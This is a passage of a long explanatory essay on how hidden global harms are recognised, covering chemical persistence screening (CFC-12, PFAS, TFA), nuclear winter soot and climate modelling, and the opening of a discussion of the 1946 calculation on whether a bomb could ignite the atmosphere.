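A substance counts as persistent if it has a long half-life in any one of water, soil or sediment. The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a substance in a fish divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. If nobody has measured it, the convention allows a substitute called log K_ow. To find this value, chemists shake the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat, and compare its concentrations in the two liquids. The convention's threshold is a log K_ow of 5, which means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water.

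In 2023 the EU added hazard classes for substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic, or very persistent and very mobile. Mobile substances barely stick to soil, so they reach groundwater and are hard to filter out. Companies have until 1 November 2026 to apply the new classes to substances that were already on the market.

The Stockholm criteria let reviewers use their judgement and accept other evidence of persistence or bioaccumulation. *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals* (McLachlan, 2018) describes how reviewers did this for PFOS, a PFAS once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam. PFOS did not reach the bioaccumulation threshold of 5,000 in fish, so reviewers argued instead that its concentration rises up the food chain in air-breathing predators. McLachlan thinks the argument succeeded because people already agreed that PFOS was harmful. This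 flexibility is not much help before a substance goes on sale, when no such agreement exists.

### Testing CFC-12 against the criteria

CFC-12 has a mean atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, or a half-life of about 71 years, which is roughly 13,000 times the convention's threshold for transport through air. The numerical limits for persistence apply only to water, soil and sediment, but a substance can also qualify if it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent". CFC-12 would therefore easily meet the criteria for persistence and transport.

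CFC-12 does not meet the criterion for bioaccumulation. Its log K_ow is about 2.2, so octanol takes up only around 150 times as much of it as water does. It does not meet the criterion for toxicity either, as the guinea pig tests showed. Anyone applying all four criteria would have cleared CFC-12 in 1930, and again in 1973. McLachlan notes that the criterion on adverse effects still leaves out effects on non-living systems such as the atmosphere.

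A screener in 1930 using a rule based only on lifetime and spread would have flagged CFC-12 by assuming that a gas with no known means of removal would last. The screener could not have calculated its lifetime, because chemists did not understand how hydroxyl cleans the lower atmosphere until about 1970. More than 40 years before Rowland and Molina, the flag would have raised the question of where the gas ends up. It would not have revealed the danger to ozone, and a ban based on the flag alone would have left people with refrigerators that leaked poisonous gas.

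### Screening the chemicals on the market

In *Identifying New Persistent and Bioaccumulative Organics Among Chemicals in Commerce* (2010), Philip Howard and Derek Muir searched Canadian and American inventories of commercial chemicals for pollutants that nobody was monitoring. According to project slides in the US Environmental Protection Agency's archive, they estimated each substance's properties from its molecular structure, applied their own judgement, and checked whether laboratories could detect the candidates with existing methods. From 22,263 substances they picked 610, or just under 3%.

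In *Screening for PBT chemicals among the “existing” and “new” chemicals* (2012), Strempel and colleagues compared about 95,000 chemicals with the EU's thresholds for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances. Working mostly from estimated properties, they flagged about 3%, or nearly 3,000. The share was 5% among 2,781 chemicals introduced since 1981, so newer products were not obviously safer. The persistence estimates were the largest source of uncertainty in the total number flagged.

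Neither search was designed to find another CFC-12, because both selected only substances that bioaccumulate. A review published by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV) found that most such screenings also left out long-range transport.

Environmental chemists have since tried a ranking closer to what MacLeod and colleagues proposed. They took 8,648 organic chemicals made in OECD countries, multiplied each one's estimated persistence by the distance it would travel in air or water, and compared the results with those of 148 well-studied pollutants. In the air ranking, 155 chemicals scored higher than 90% of the reference pollutants. In the water ranking, 405 did, and 299 of these did not score that high on any other ranking, including the two that counted bioaccumulation. A conventional search would probably have missed most of those 299.

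Dichloromethane, a solvent that atmospheric chemists had recently identified as a growing threat to ozone, scored high for air. This is encouraging, but it was not a prediction, because the threat was already known. Decabromobiphenyl, a flame retardant that hardly evaporates, also scored high for air, which looks like an error. The screening had to leave out nearly 4,000 substances from the original list, mostly because they form ions in water, which the software handles badly. PFOA and TFA both form ions, so this method could not have ranked them.

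The ranking also ignores how much of each substance people make and release. *Integration of production and use information into an exposure-based screening approach* (Plaza-Hernández, Legler and MacLeod, 2021) adds this information for contaminants of concern in the Arctic. The added information improves the estimate of present exposure, but a new product has no sales record, and its eventual use may be far larger than its makers expect.

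### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 of 10,000 substances would do global harm. A test that catches 90% of harmful substances finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless substances, it adds about 500 false flags. Because harmless substances are so much more common, fewer than one in 50 flagged substances is harmful, even though the test is right about 95% of the time.

That is tolerable if the next test is cheap enough. Suppose a computer estimate costs 10 euros per substance and a laboratory study costs 5,000 euros. Studying all 10,000 substances would cost 50 million euros. Screening them first and studying only the 509 flagged would cost about 2.6 million, but would miss one harmful substance. If the laboratory study had the same error rates as the computer estimate, and its errors were unrelated to the estimate's, it would flag about 8 harmful substances and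 25 harmless ones.

In practice, different tests' mistakes may well be related. Two tests for poisoning would both pass CFC-12, however accurate each was. No one can measure what share of unknown harms a test catches, because people can only check it against harms they have already discovered.

McLachlan gives an example of a screening result that a simple second test calls into question. On a first reading, D4, a silicone ingredient used in personal care products, meets all four Stockholm criteria. It has a half-life in sediment of 242 to 365 days and a bioconcentration factor of 12,400, is found in Arctic air, and harms aquatic animals at concentrations above 5 micrograms per litre.

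But D4 meets them in different parts of the environment. It travels through air and breaks down quickly in water, so very little reaches the sediment, where it would last. In modelling that McLachlan reviews, Xu and Wania compared D4 with PCB 180, a banned industrial compound, by simulating 30 years of emissions at 1,000 tonnes a year. About 200 tonnes of PCB 180 accumulated in the Arctic, compared with half a kilogram of D4. In another run, the amount of D4 in the environment fell about 300-fold within six months after emissions stopped.

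McLachlan concludes that assessors should rely less on separate thresholds and more on models that compare expected exposure with harmful levels. He discloses past funding from silicone producers and Unilever for his research on such compounds, though none for this paper. EU regulators used their own criteria and reached a different verdict, listing D4 as a substance of very high concern in 2018. The models are good evidence that D4 poses little threat to remote regions, but they do not show whether it harms rivers near its sources.

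McLachlan considers false flags less serious than misses, because a later stage can correct them. False flags still take up reviewers' time and leave producers unsure whether they may keep selling the product.

### The substitutes for CFCs

Chemical companies studied the replacements for CFCs before selling them widely. In the late 1980s, CFC producers set up the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) and commissioned reviews from scientists in universities, government laboratories and industry. The reviews appeared as an appendix to the 1989 international ozone assessment. They covered how long each candidate would last, what it would break down into and where those substances would go.

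The main candidates to replace CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. Both contain hydrogen, so hydroxyl radicals can break them down in the lower atmosphere. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, lasts about 14 years in the atmosphere.

The reviewers recognised that both groups are greenhouse gases. Their models estimated that a kilogram of HFC-134a has roughly a tenth of the warming effect of a kilogram of CFC-12, close to the IPCC's current figure of about an eighth. AFEAS and the US Department of Energy then paid for a comparison of whole machines, including the electricity they used. In most refrigerators, the carbon dioxide from generating that electricity caused more warming than the leaking gas.

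Total warming also depends on how much gas people use. In *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* (2009), Guus Velders and colleagues projected that, without controls, the HFCs emitted in 2050 would have 9 to 19% of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide emitted that year. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included HFCs among the gases rich countries promised to reduce, but set no separate limit for them. Governments first agreed to cut HFCs worldwide in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, 27 years after the AFEAS reviews.

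Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, who work on climate policy, wrote in The New Indian Express in October 2026 that full implementation of the Kigali Amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. More than 20 countries have yet to join. AFEAS had identified the hazard correctly, but there was no agreement on how much HFC use would be too much.

#### Trifluoroacetic acid

The AFEAS reviewers also expected some of the substitutes to form TFA, and the programme funded years of research on it. *Environmental Risk Assessment of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (1999), by Boutonnet and colleagues, many of them industry scientists, predicted that rain would contain about 0.1 micrograms of TFA per litre by 2010. The most sensitive alga in their tests showed no effect at 100 micrograms per litre, about a thousand times the predicted concentration. They concluded that TFA from the substitutes posed no threat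 to the environment.

Others were less sure. In 1995 Tromp and colleagues modelled seasonal wetlands, where water evaporates and leaves TFA behind, and found that concentrations there could rise far above those in rain. That year, as Scheringer and colleagues recount, Schwarzbach warned that several substitutes would turn into an extremely persistent acid. Governments approved the substitutes anyway, and scientific panels under the Montreal Protocol have since repeatedly judged the risk from TFA to be low.

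The forecast for TFA in rain seems to have had the right order of magnitude. In 2018 and 2019 Freeling and colleagues measured an average of 0.34 micrograms per litre in German rain and snow, about three times the predicted level, though one industrial country may not represent the world. The forecasters could not foresee the next change of refrigerant. To reduce warming, manufacturers moved from HFCs to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days or weeks. Between 7 and 20% of HFC-134a molecules become TFA, compared with practically all molecules of HFO-1234yf, its replacement in cars, so a tonne of the newer gas produces 5 to 13 times as much TFA.

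HFO-1234yf would also pass a screening based only on the lifetime of the gas itself. The Stockholm criteria require information on breakdown products "where relevant", and for HFO-1234yf only the breakdown products persist. A screening for lifetime has to follow a substance and its breakdown products until nothing durable is left, as Molina and Rowland did with chlorine.

#### Regulation in late 2026

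No worldwide treaty limits TFA itself. In 2025 German authorities proposed that the EU classify it as toxic for reproduction, very persistent and very mobile. The European Commission decides on classification after the EU chemicals agency's risk committee gives an opinion, and classification alone does not ban a substance.

The Stockholm Convention already covers several other PFAS: PFOS since 2009, PFOA since 2019, PFHxS since 2022 and a group of longer-chain acids since 2025. Since January 2026, the EU has limited the combined concentration of 20 PFAS in drinking water to 0.1 micrograms per litre, but TFA is not one of the 20. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in May 2025 that it would keep its drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to drop those for four other PFAS.

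A much broader EU restriction is still pending. In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS as a single class, mainly because they persist in the environment or break down into substances that do. The EU's chemicals agency published a revised version in August 2025 and planned to finish its scientific evaluation in 2026, before the Commission and the member states decide.

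### Is persistence alone enough?

The EU proposal rests on an argument that Cousins and colleagues make for organic chemicals in general. They hold that high persistence, for example a half-life above six months, should be enough to justify regulation, even if a substance neither accumulates in animals nor appears toxic. As a persistent chemical builds up, it becomes more likely to have some effect, known or unknown. Once the effect is discovered, only the most contaminated sites can be cleaned up.

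To show that the build-up does not depend on a chemical's other properties, they modelled four imaginary chemicals entering the air at the same rate in a simplified world of air, surface ocean and soil. Two had half-lives of 2 days and two had half-lives of 2,000 days. In each pair, one dissolved far more readily in fat than the other. Both long-lived chemicals kept building up, regardless of how readily they dissolved in fat.

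*The PFAS Conundrum* (2025) objects that persistence is a physical and chemical property, not a toxic effect. On this view, a durable chemical is hazardous only if it also accumulates in organisms and is toxic at the levels they encounter. The paper's example of useful durability is iron, which carries oxygen in the blood, but Cousins and colleagues exclude metals and minerals from their proposal. CFC-12 is a counterexample to the objection because it damaged the ozone layer without meeting either condition.

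A better objection is that the model cannot show when a build-up becomes dangerous, because its emission rate is arbitrary and it compares the chemicals only with one another. A factory releasing one kilogram a year of an indestructible chemical would release a tonne in 1,000 years. Mixed through the top 100 metres of the ocean, that tonne would produce a concentration of about 0.03 picograms per litre, roughly 1/2,000 of the concentration of PFOA in Tibetan rain. Cousins and colleagues could fairly reply that emissions of a successful product would not stay at one kilogram a year.

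Some uses also depend on durability, as *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* (2026) acknowledges. A durable material sealed inside a machine differs from a propellant released straight into the air. Persistence alone seems a good reason to restrict large open uses and to require makers to show where a substance ends up, but a weaker reason to ban small uses from which almost nothing escapes.

### More substances than assessors

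*Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (Zhanyun Wang and colleagues, 2020) combined 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions to reach an estimate of 350,000 chemicals and mixtures. Companies had kept the identities of more than 50,000 confidential, and descriptions of up to 70,000 others were ambiguous. Outside scientists cannot estimate a molecule's properties without knowing its structure.

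If a screening flagged 3% of the total, as the inventory searches did, it would leave about 10,500 substances for closer study. By McLachlan's count, the Stockholm Convention had added 16 substances to its original 12 by the end of 2017, about one a year. Tolls (2022) estimates in *Making persistence assessment work* that about 8,600 substances registered in the EU might need a persistence assessment, and he doubts there are enough experts to do the work. Tolls works for Henkel, a chemical company that would have to pay for some of those assessments, but regulators are also short of experts.

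Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) argued that humanity has already crossed the planetary boundary for synthetic substances, because production is growing faster than anyone can assess it. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, replies that the ability to assess chemicals is a limit of society, not of the planet. He is right that a backlog of untested chemicals does not show that the Earth has passed a threshold. He still thinks we have probably crossed one, though nobody knows where it lies.

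Scheringer and colleagues doubt that regulators will get much more capacity, so they propose assessing similar chemicals as a group and reducing the number of uses. Grouping also stops a producer from replacing a restricted chemical with a close relative that nobody has tested. But it is hard to decide how similar the members of a group must be. *The PFAS Conundrum* objects that regulators have no basis for calling the risk from all PFAS unacceptable, because toxicity data exist for only a fraction of them. All PFAS either persist or break down into products that do, so the case for treating them as one class is much stronger if persistence alone is enough to make the risk unacceptable.

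## Why was nuclear winter recognised only decades after the bomb?

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a large nuclear war if soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight for months or years. In 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima burned, scientists first published a calculation of what the smoke would do. By then the world's arsenals held more than 50,000 warheads, and governments had studied nuclear explosions for decades. Physicists had even checked before the first test whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

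The broadest official study before 1982 was the National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* (1975). The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency requested it in April 1974 because earlier studies had mostly dealt with the countries under attack. The committee assumed a war of 10,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT) and asked what would happen in distant countries. The study covered the atmosphere and climate, wild ecosystems, farming, water, and human health and genes.

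The main atmospheric worry was ozone loss. A nuclear fireball heats the air until nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, the same ozone-destroying gases that supersonic aircraft emit. The committee estimated that the northern hemisphere would lose 30 to 70% of its ozone and the southern 20 to 40%, with recovery in about 3 to 10 years. These figures come from the agency's summary in Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The other global change it lists is high-altitude dust, a smaller worry because dust from large volcanic eruptions had caused no worldwide catastrophe.

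The agency praised the study for looking into "all possible consequences". But the summary has no heading for smoke from burning cities.

Allied bombing had already provided evidence about burning cities by causing firestorms in Hamburg and Dresden. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single column of rising air, which draws in wind from every side, and nearly everything inside burns. The column over Hamburg in July 1943 rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, according to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress.

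Nuclear testing did little to draw attention to smoke. Governments exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, but mostly over deserts, coral atolls and Arctic islands, where there was little to burn. Scientists learned a great deal about blast and fallout from these tests, but almost nothing about city fires. Lynn Eden argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2003) that American war planners calculated blast damage in detail but left out fire damage, which they thought too unpredictable to count.

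No one had noticed a change in climate after the fires of 1945. Alan Robock and Brian Zambri later estimated that American raids on 69 Japanese cities that year produced about half a million tonnes of soot, but they found no clear cooling in the temperature records.

### From ozone to smoke

Crutzen's work on ozone led him to study the smoke from a nuclear war. *Ambio*, the journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked him to write about the atmosphere after such a war, and he worked on the article with the American chemist John Birks. The threat to ozone looked weaker by then, because both superpowers had replaced many of their largest warheads with smaller ones, whose fireballs do not rise as far into the stratosphere. But Crutzen had also been studying forest fires, and in 1980 he and Wolfgang Seiler had estimated how much gas and smoke burning vegetation releases worldwide.

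Crutzen and Birks applied this kind of estimate to forest fires started by a war. They calculated that the fires would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles across half of the northern hemisphere and cut summer noon sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not calculate how cold it would get.

The two assessments drew on what their authors happened to know. The 1975 committee included nitrogen oxides because research on aircraft had just shown that they mattered, and smoke entered the discussion because one of the people revising the ozone estimate had worked on fires. Smoke was an omitted pathway, like the reactions on cloud particles that caused the ozone hole. Better chemistry could have narrowed the committee's 30 to 70% range but would not have led it to smoke.

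Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first estimates of the cooling in *Science* in 1983, in a paper known as TTAPS after their initials. They modelled wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons and included smoke from city fires as well as forest fires. Their baseline war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, nearly two-thirds of it from cities and fuel stores. In the model, temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell by about 35°C, to a minimum of −23°C.

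The cold depended on the smoke's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks. At an optical depth of τ, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is exp(−τ). That share is 61% at an optical depth of 0.5 and only 14% at 2, although some scattered light also reaches the ground. TTAPS found optical depths from about 0.5 to 20, lasting three or four weeks after a major war.

In their most controversial result, the five scientists calculated that as little as 100 megatons dropped on large cities could keep the average optical depth over the northern hemisphere above 2 for weeks and bring frost to land areas even in summer. A fiftieth of the baseline yield could do this because cities hold a great deal of fuel in a small area. Sagan then argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the danger began somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, far fewer than either superpower owned.

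### The chain of factors

Researchers estimate the soot from a nuclear war in the way that Seiler and Crutzen estimated emissions from vegetation fires:

soot emitted = area burned × fuel per area × fraction burned × soot per kilogram burned

Researchers then multiply the amount of smoke by the fraction that rain does not remove and the fraction that reaches the stratosphere. How long the smoke stays aloft determines how long the cold lasts.

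TTAPS, for example, assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs would burn. With 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of it consumed and 3.4% of that turning into smoke, the result is about 117 million tonnes. (Smoke includes all the particles from a fire. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark part that absorbs sunlight, and TTAPS put it at about 30% of the smoke.)

Every factor is uncertain. A German fire chief put the fuel load in Hamburg at 156 kilograms per square metre, while a survey of American cities in 1991 found averages of 14 to 21. Some researchers estimate fuel from population, and Toon has used 11 tonnes per person. Others who checked this method in Washington, D.C., found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on the district.

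The fraction burned depends on whether a firestorm forms. According to rules derived from the wartime fires, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, fire in half the buildings at once, light winds and an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city. But the National Academies point out that most climate studies assume every explosion starts a firestorm.

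Soot yields vary even more. Burning buildings give off about 8 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel and forests about half a gram, while the oil burned at sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill gave off 39 to 53 grams. In 2019, Toon and his colleagues used a figure of 20 grams for a nuclear attack.

How long the smoke stays in the air depends mainly on its height. Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere has hardly any rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot that reaches the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, can rise further because it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, and the warm air carries it upward.

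#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a war burns 5,000 square kilometres of city, and suppose the high estimate for each of five factors is twice the low one.

| Factor | Low estimate | Running total | High estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 25 kg | 125 million tonnes of fuel | 50 kg | 250 million tonnes of fuel |
| Fraction burned | 40% | 50 million tonnes burned | 80% | 200 million tonnes burned |
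| Soot per kilogram burned | 10 g | 0.5 million tonnes of soot | 20 g | 4 million tonnes of soot |
| Fraction surviving rain | 40% | 0.2 million tonnes | 80% | 3.2 million tonnes |
| Fraction reaching the stratosphere | 50% | 0.1 million tonnes | 100% | 3.2 million tonnes |

The high result is 32 times the low one (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In climate models, sunlight at the Earth's surface falls by about 2.7 watts per square metre for each million tonnes of soot still aloft in the second year, according to the National Academies. The low result would therefore reduce sunlight by about 0.3 watts per square metre, which might be hard to detect, and the high one by nearly 9.

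How long the soot stays aloft is also uncertain. When modellers put the same 5 million tonnes of soot into two climate models, its mean lifetime was two to three years in one and about eight years in the other. If the soot declines exponentially, a mean lifetime of 2.5 years leaves 14% of it after five years, while a mean lifetime of eight years leaves 54%.

The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. Choosing a low or high value for each of the five factors gives 32 combinations. In 20 of them, two or three factors are high, and the result is 0.4 or 0.8 million tonnes. But the errors may well be related. A modeller who pictures a firestorm in a dense city centre will choose more fuel, more complete burning and a taller plume, while one who pictures a suburb full of rubble will choose lower values for all three.

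An error in the soot estimate matters less in a very large war, because more smoke makes little difference once the sky is dark. A modeller could overestimate the soot considerably and still be right that the cold would be severe. In a war between two smaller powers, the same error can determine whether the model predicts any global cooling at all.

### Winter or autumn?

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, much like the models that could not have predicted the ozone hole. It had no oceans or winds, though the five scientists estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30%. The National Research Council returned to the subject in 1985, using a baseline scenario of 6,500 megatons and 180 million tonnes of smoke. In that scenario, temperatures fell by 10 to 20°C and reached their lowest point within 10 to 25 days.

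In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the climate after a nuclear war would be more like autumn than winter. In their three-dimensional model, summer temperatures over the northern continents fell by roughly 10 to 15°C. The sea kept coasts mild, winds carried warmth inland and rain removed much of the smoke. They also saw no sharp threshold of the kind Sagan had described.

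"Nuclear autumn" sounds gentler than it is, since a 10°C drop in July would destroy most harvests in the region. The TTAPS scientists largely accepted the revision. In 1990 they estimated that summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes would fall by 10 to 20°C on average, and by up to 35°C in some places.

Interest revived in 2007, after computers had become fast enough to simulate the whole atmosphere for years instead of weeks. Toon (2007), in *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, studied wars between smaller powers, in which each country suffers 50 explosions the size of Hiroshima's. The soot produced would range from 0.85 million tonnes in Israel to 5.2 million in China. When Robock and colleagues put 5 million tonnes into a climate model, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C and precipitation fell by about 10%. The effect lasted roughly ten years because the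 soot rose into the stratosphere, a process the older models had mostly missed. In a second study, they simulated a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. The world cooled by 7 to 8°C, more than their estimate of about 5°C for the last ice age.

#### The Los Alamos results

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. They modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, with 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions. The simulated fires produced up to 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.2 million rose above 12 kilometres, and the change in temperature was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

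The two groups agree fairly well about how the climate responds to soot, but they disagree about the fires. When Reisner's group put 5 million tonnes of soot straight into the stratosphere, their simulated climate cooled by up to 2°C, more than in Robock's model. Reisner's group assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which the National Academies treat as equal to a yield of 1,000 grams per kilogram. On that basis, their fires consumed only about 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. At Toon's yield of 20 grams per kilogram, 5 million tonnes of soot requires 250 million tonnes of fuel, nearly 70 times as much. The groups' soot totals look similar only because the large differences in fuel and soot yield cancel out.

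Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos group had taken its fuel figures from an American suburb, whereas the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities are far denser. This criticism seems right, and it matters because a fire with little fuel cannot become a firestorm. The Los Alamos group then ran a case with 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre, more than four times the figure for Hamburg. This produced a firestorm, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. However, the simulation covered only a few hours, and soot may need days to warm up and rise.

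Other researchers have since found that moisture affects the result, because water vapour in a plume releases heat as it condenses, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. In simulations at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in 2020, smoke that stopped at 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate, while hotter fires had larger effects. Neither side has shown which kind of fire a modern city would produce.

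#### From soot to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran models of climate, crops and fisheries with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. With 5 million tonnes, the calories from crops and fish fell by about 7% over five years, and about 250 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. With 150 million tonnes, calorie production fell by about 90% within three or four years, and more than 5 billion people would have no food.

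These figures assume that countries stop trading food. People might do better by eating grain they now feed to animals or by switching to hardier crops, or worse if fuel and fertiliser also ran out. The larger uncertainty is the amount of soot, which Xia's group took as given. Their estimate for the smallest war applies only if about 5 million tonnes stays aloft. If the Los Alamos figure of 0.2 million is right, the war would still kill people in the bombed cities, but most of that famine would not occur.

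| Study | War | Smoke or soot | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | 5,750 or 10,000 megatons | 200–400 million tonnes of smoke | not calculated |
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 million tonnes of smoke | about 35°C inland |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tonnes of smoke | 10–20°C |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | large superpower war | about 180 million tonnes of smoke | roughly 10–15°C on land in summer |
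| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs | 5 million tonnes of soot | 1.25°C, global average |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes of soot | 7–8°C, global average |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs | 3.7 million tonnes of soot, 0.2 million above 12 km | no significant change |
| Xia and colleagues, 2022 | six wars | 5–150 million tonnes of soot | from 1–2°C to roughly 10°C, global average |

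The older studies give land temperatures and the newer ones mostly give global averages, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

### What large fires and volcanoes can test

The dispute depends on how much soot a modern city would send into the stratosphere after a nuclear attack. Nobody can measure this at full scale without burning a city, but scientists can test the steps in the process separately by studying fires and volcanic eruptions that happen anyway.

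Wildfires have confirmed that smoke can lift itself. In 2017 smoke from fires in western Canada rose to 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for almost nine months. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Using satellite estimates of how much smoke those fires gave off, the National Academies' committee calculated that 28% of it reached the stratosphere. The uncertainty was 27 percentage points either way, so the share could be almost nothing or more than half.

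Wildfire smoke is only a partial stand-in for city smoke. A model could reproduce the rise of the Australian smoke by assuming it was 2.5% soot. Some simulations of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure soot, which rises faster and higher and so stays up longer. City smoke probably contains more soot than wildfire smoke but is not pure soot.

Wildfires also show how much the height of soot matters. The world's vegetation fires emit 2 to 4 million tonnes of soot every year, not much less than the 5 million in the smaller war that Robock modelled. They do not cause a global winter, because most of that soot stays low and soon rains out.

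In 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Some of the scientists who had warned of nuclear winter, including Sagan and Turco, feared that the smoke would rise high enough to disturb the weather in southern Asia, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere and had little effect outside the region. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how high smoke will rise, though the oil burned at hundreds of separate wells rather than in a single firestorm.

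Volcanic eruptions let modellers check how well they predict the effect of dimmer sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put a known amount of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree. However, sulphate droplets mostly scatter light and do not rise higher by themselves as soot does.

Significant ozone loss also followed the smoke from the Australian fires, an effect that nobody was testing for. Smoke particles appear to free chlorine much as polar cloud particles do. According to the National Academies, studies of nuclear war had not yet included these reactions. Estimates of ozone loss had already grown again because soot could warm parts of the stratosphere by up to 80°C and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. After 50 years, ozone loss is again a serious concern, through mechanisms that the 1975 committee did not consider.

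### The official reviews of 2025 to 2027

The National Academies published their review on 25 June 2025 (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The committee did no modelling of its own and endorsed no figure for soot or cooling. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how weapons would be used, how cities would burn and how societies would react. It concluded that nobody can yet give precise outcomes for any particular war, because uncertainty builds up from each step to the next.

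Some of the committee's criticisms apply to the higher estimates. It noted that many studies use soot yields well above those measured in real fires, and called it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire. It also thought that countries would probably use about half of their weapons, not all. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. But the committee did not say that nuclear winter is impossible. It asked US agencies to pay for several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. This would show which disagreements come from the models and which from the assumptions about fire, though models that all omit the same process would still agree.

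The United Nations is preparing a review too. The General Assembly voted for an independent scientific panel on 24 December 2024, and its work covers climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has 21 members, and the last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Some nuclear-armed states did not want a new study, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will.

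Jiji Press's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes one member, Tomonaga, as hoping to show that a nuclear war would annihilate humanity. That outcome is worse than any of Xia's cases, and announcing this hope before the research is done is awkward. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 and had a further session scheduled in Geneva that September. Its report is due in 2027.

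## How far can a calculation that rules out catastrophe be trusted?

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Answering him required a bounding argument, a calculation or observation meant to show that a harm cannot exceed some limit or cannot happen. Studies of nuclear winter, by contrast, estimate how much harm a war would do.

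Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread around the world. In an interview quoted in *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022), Hans Bethe, later head of the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe worked on it and found such a reaction extremely unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) cites Compton's recollection that he and Oppenheimer wanted experiments to confirm that the air was safe.

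The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but the evidence for it was weaker. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe to test, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

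### Energy gained and energy lost

A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates for air at different temperatures. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose one that made the fire more likely to spread.

To estimate the energy gained, they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most any outcome could release, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. Lacking measurements, they also treated every direct hit between two nuclei as a fusion. To estimate the energy lost, they counted only the X-rays that fast electrons emit when passing nuclei, which escape because air is transparent to them.

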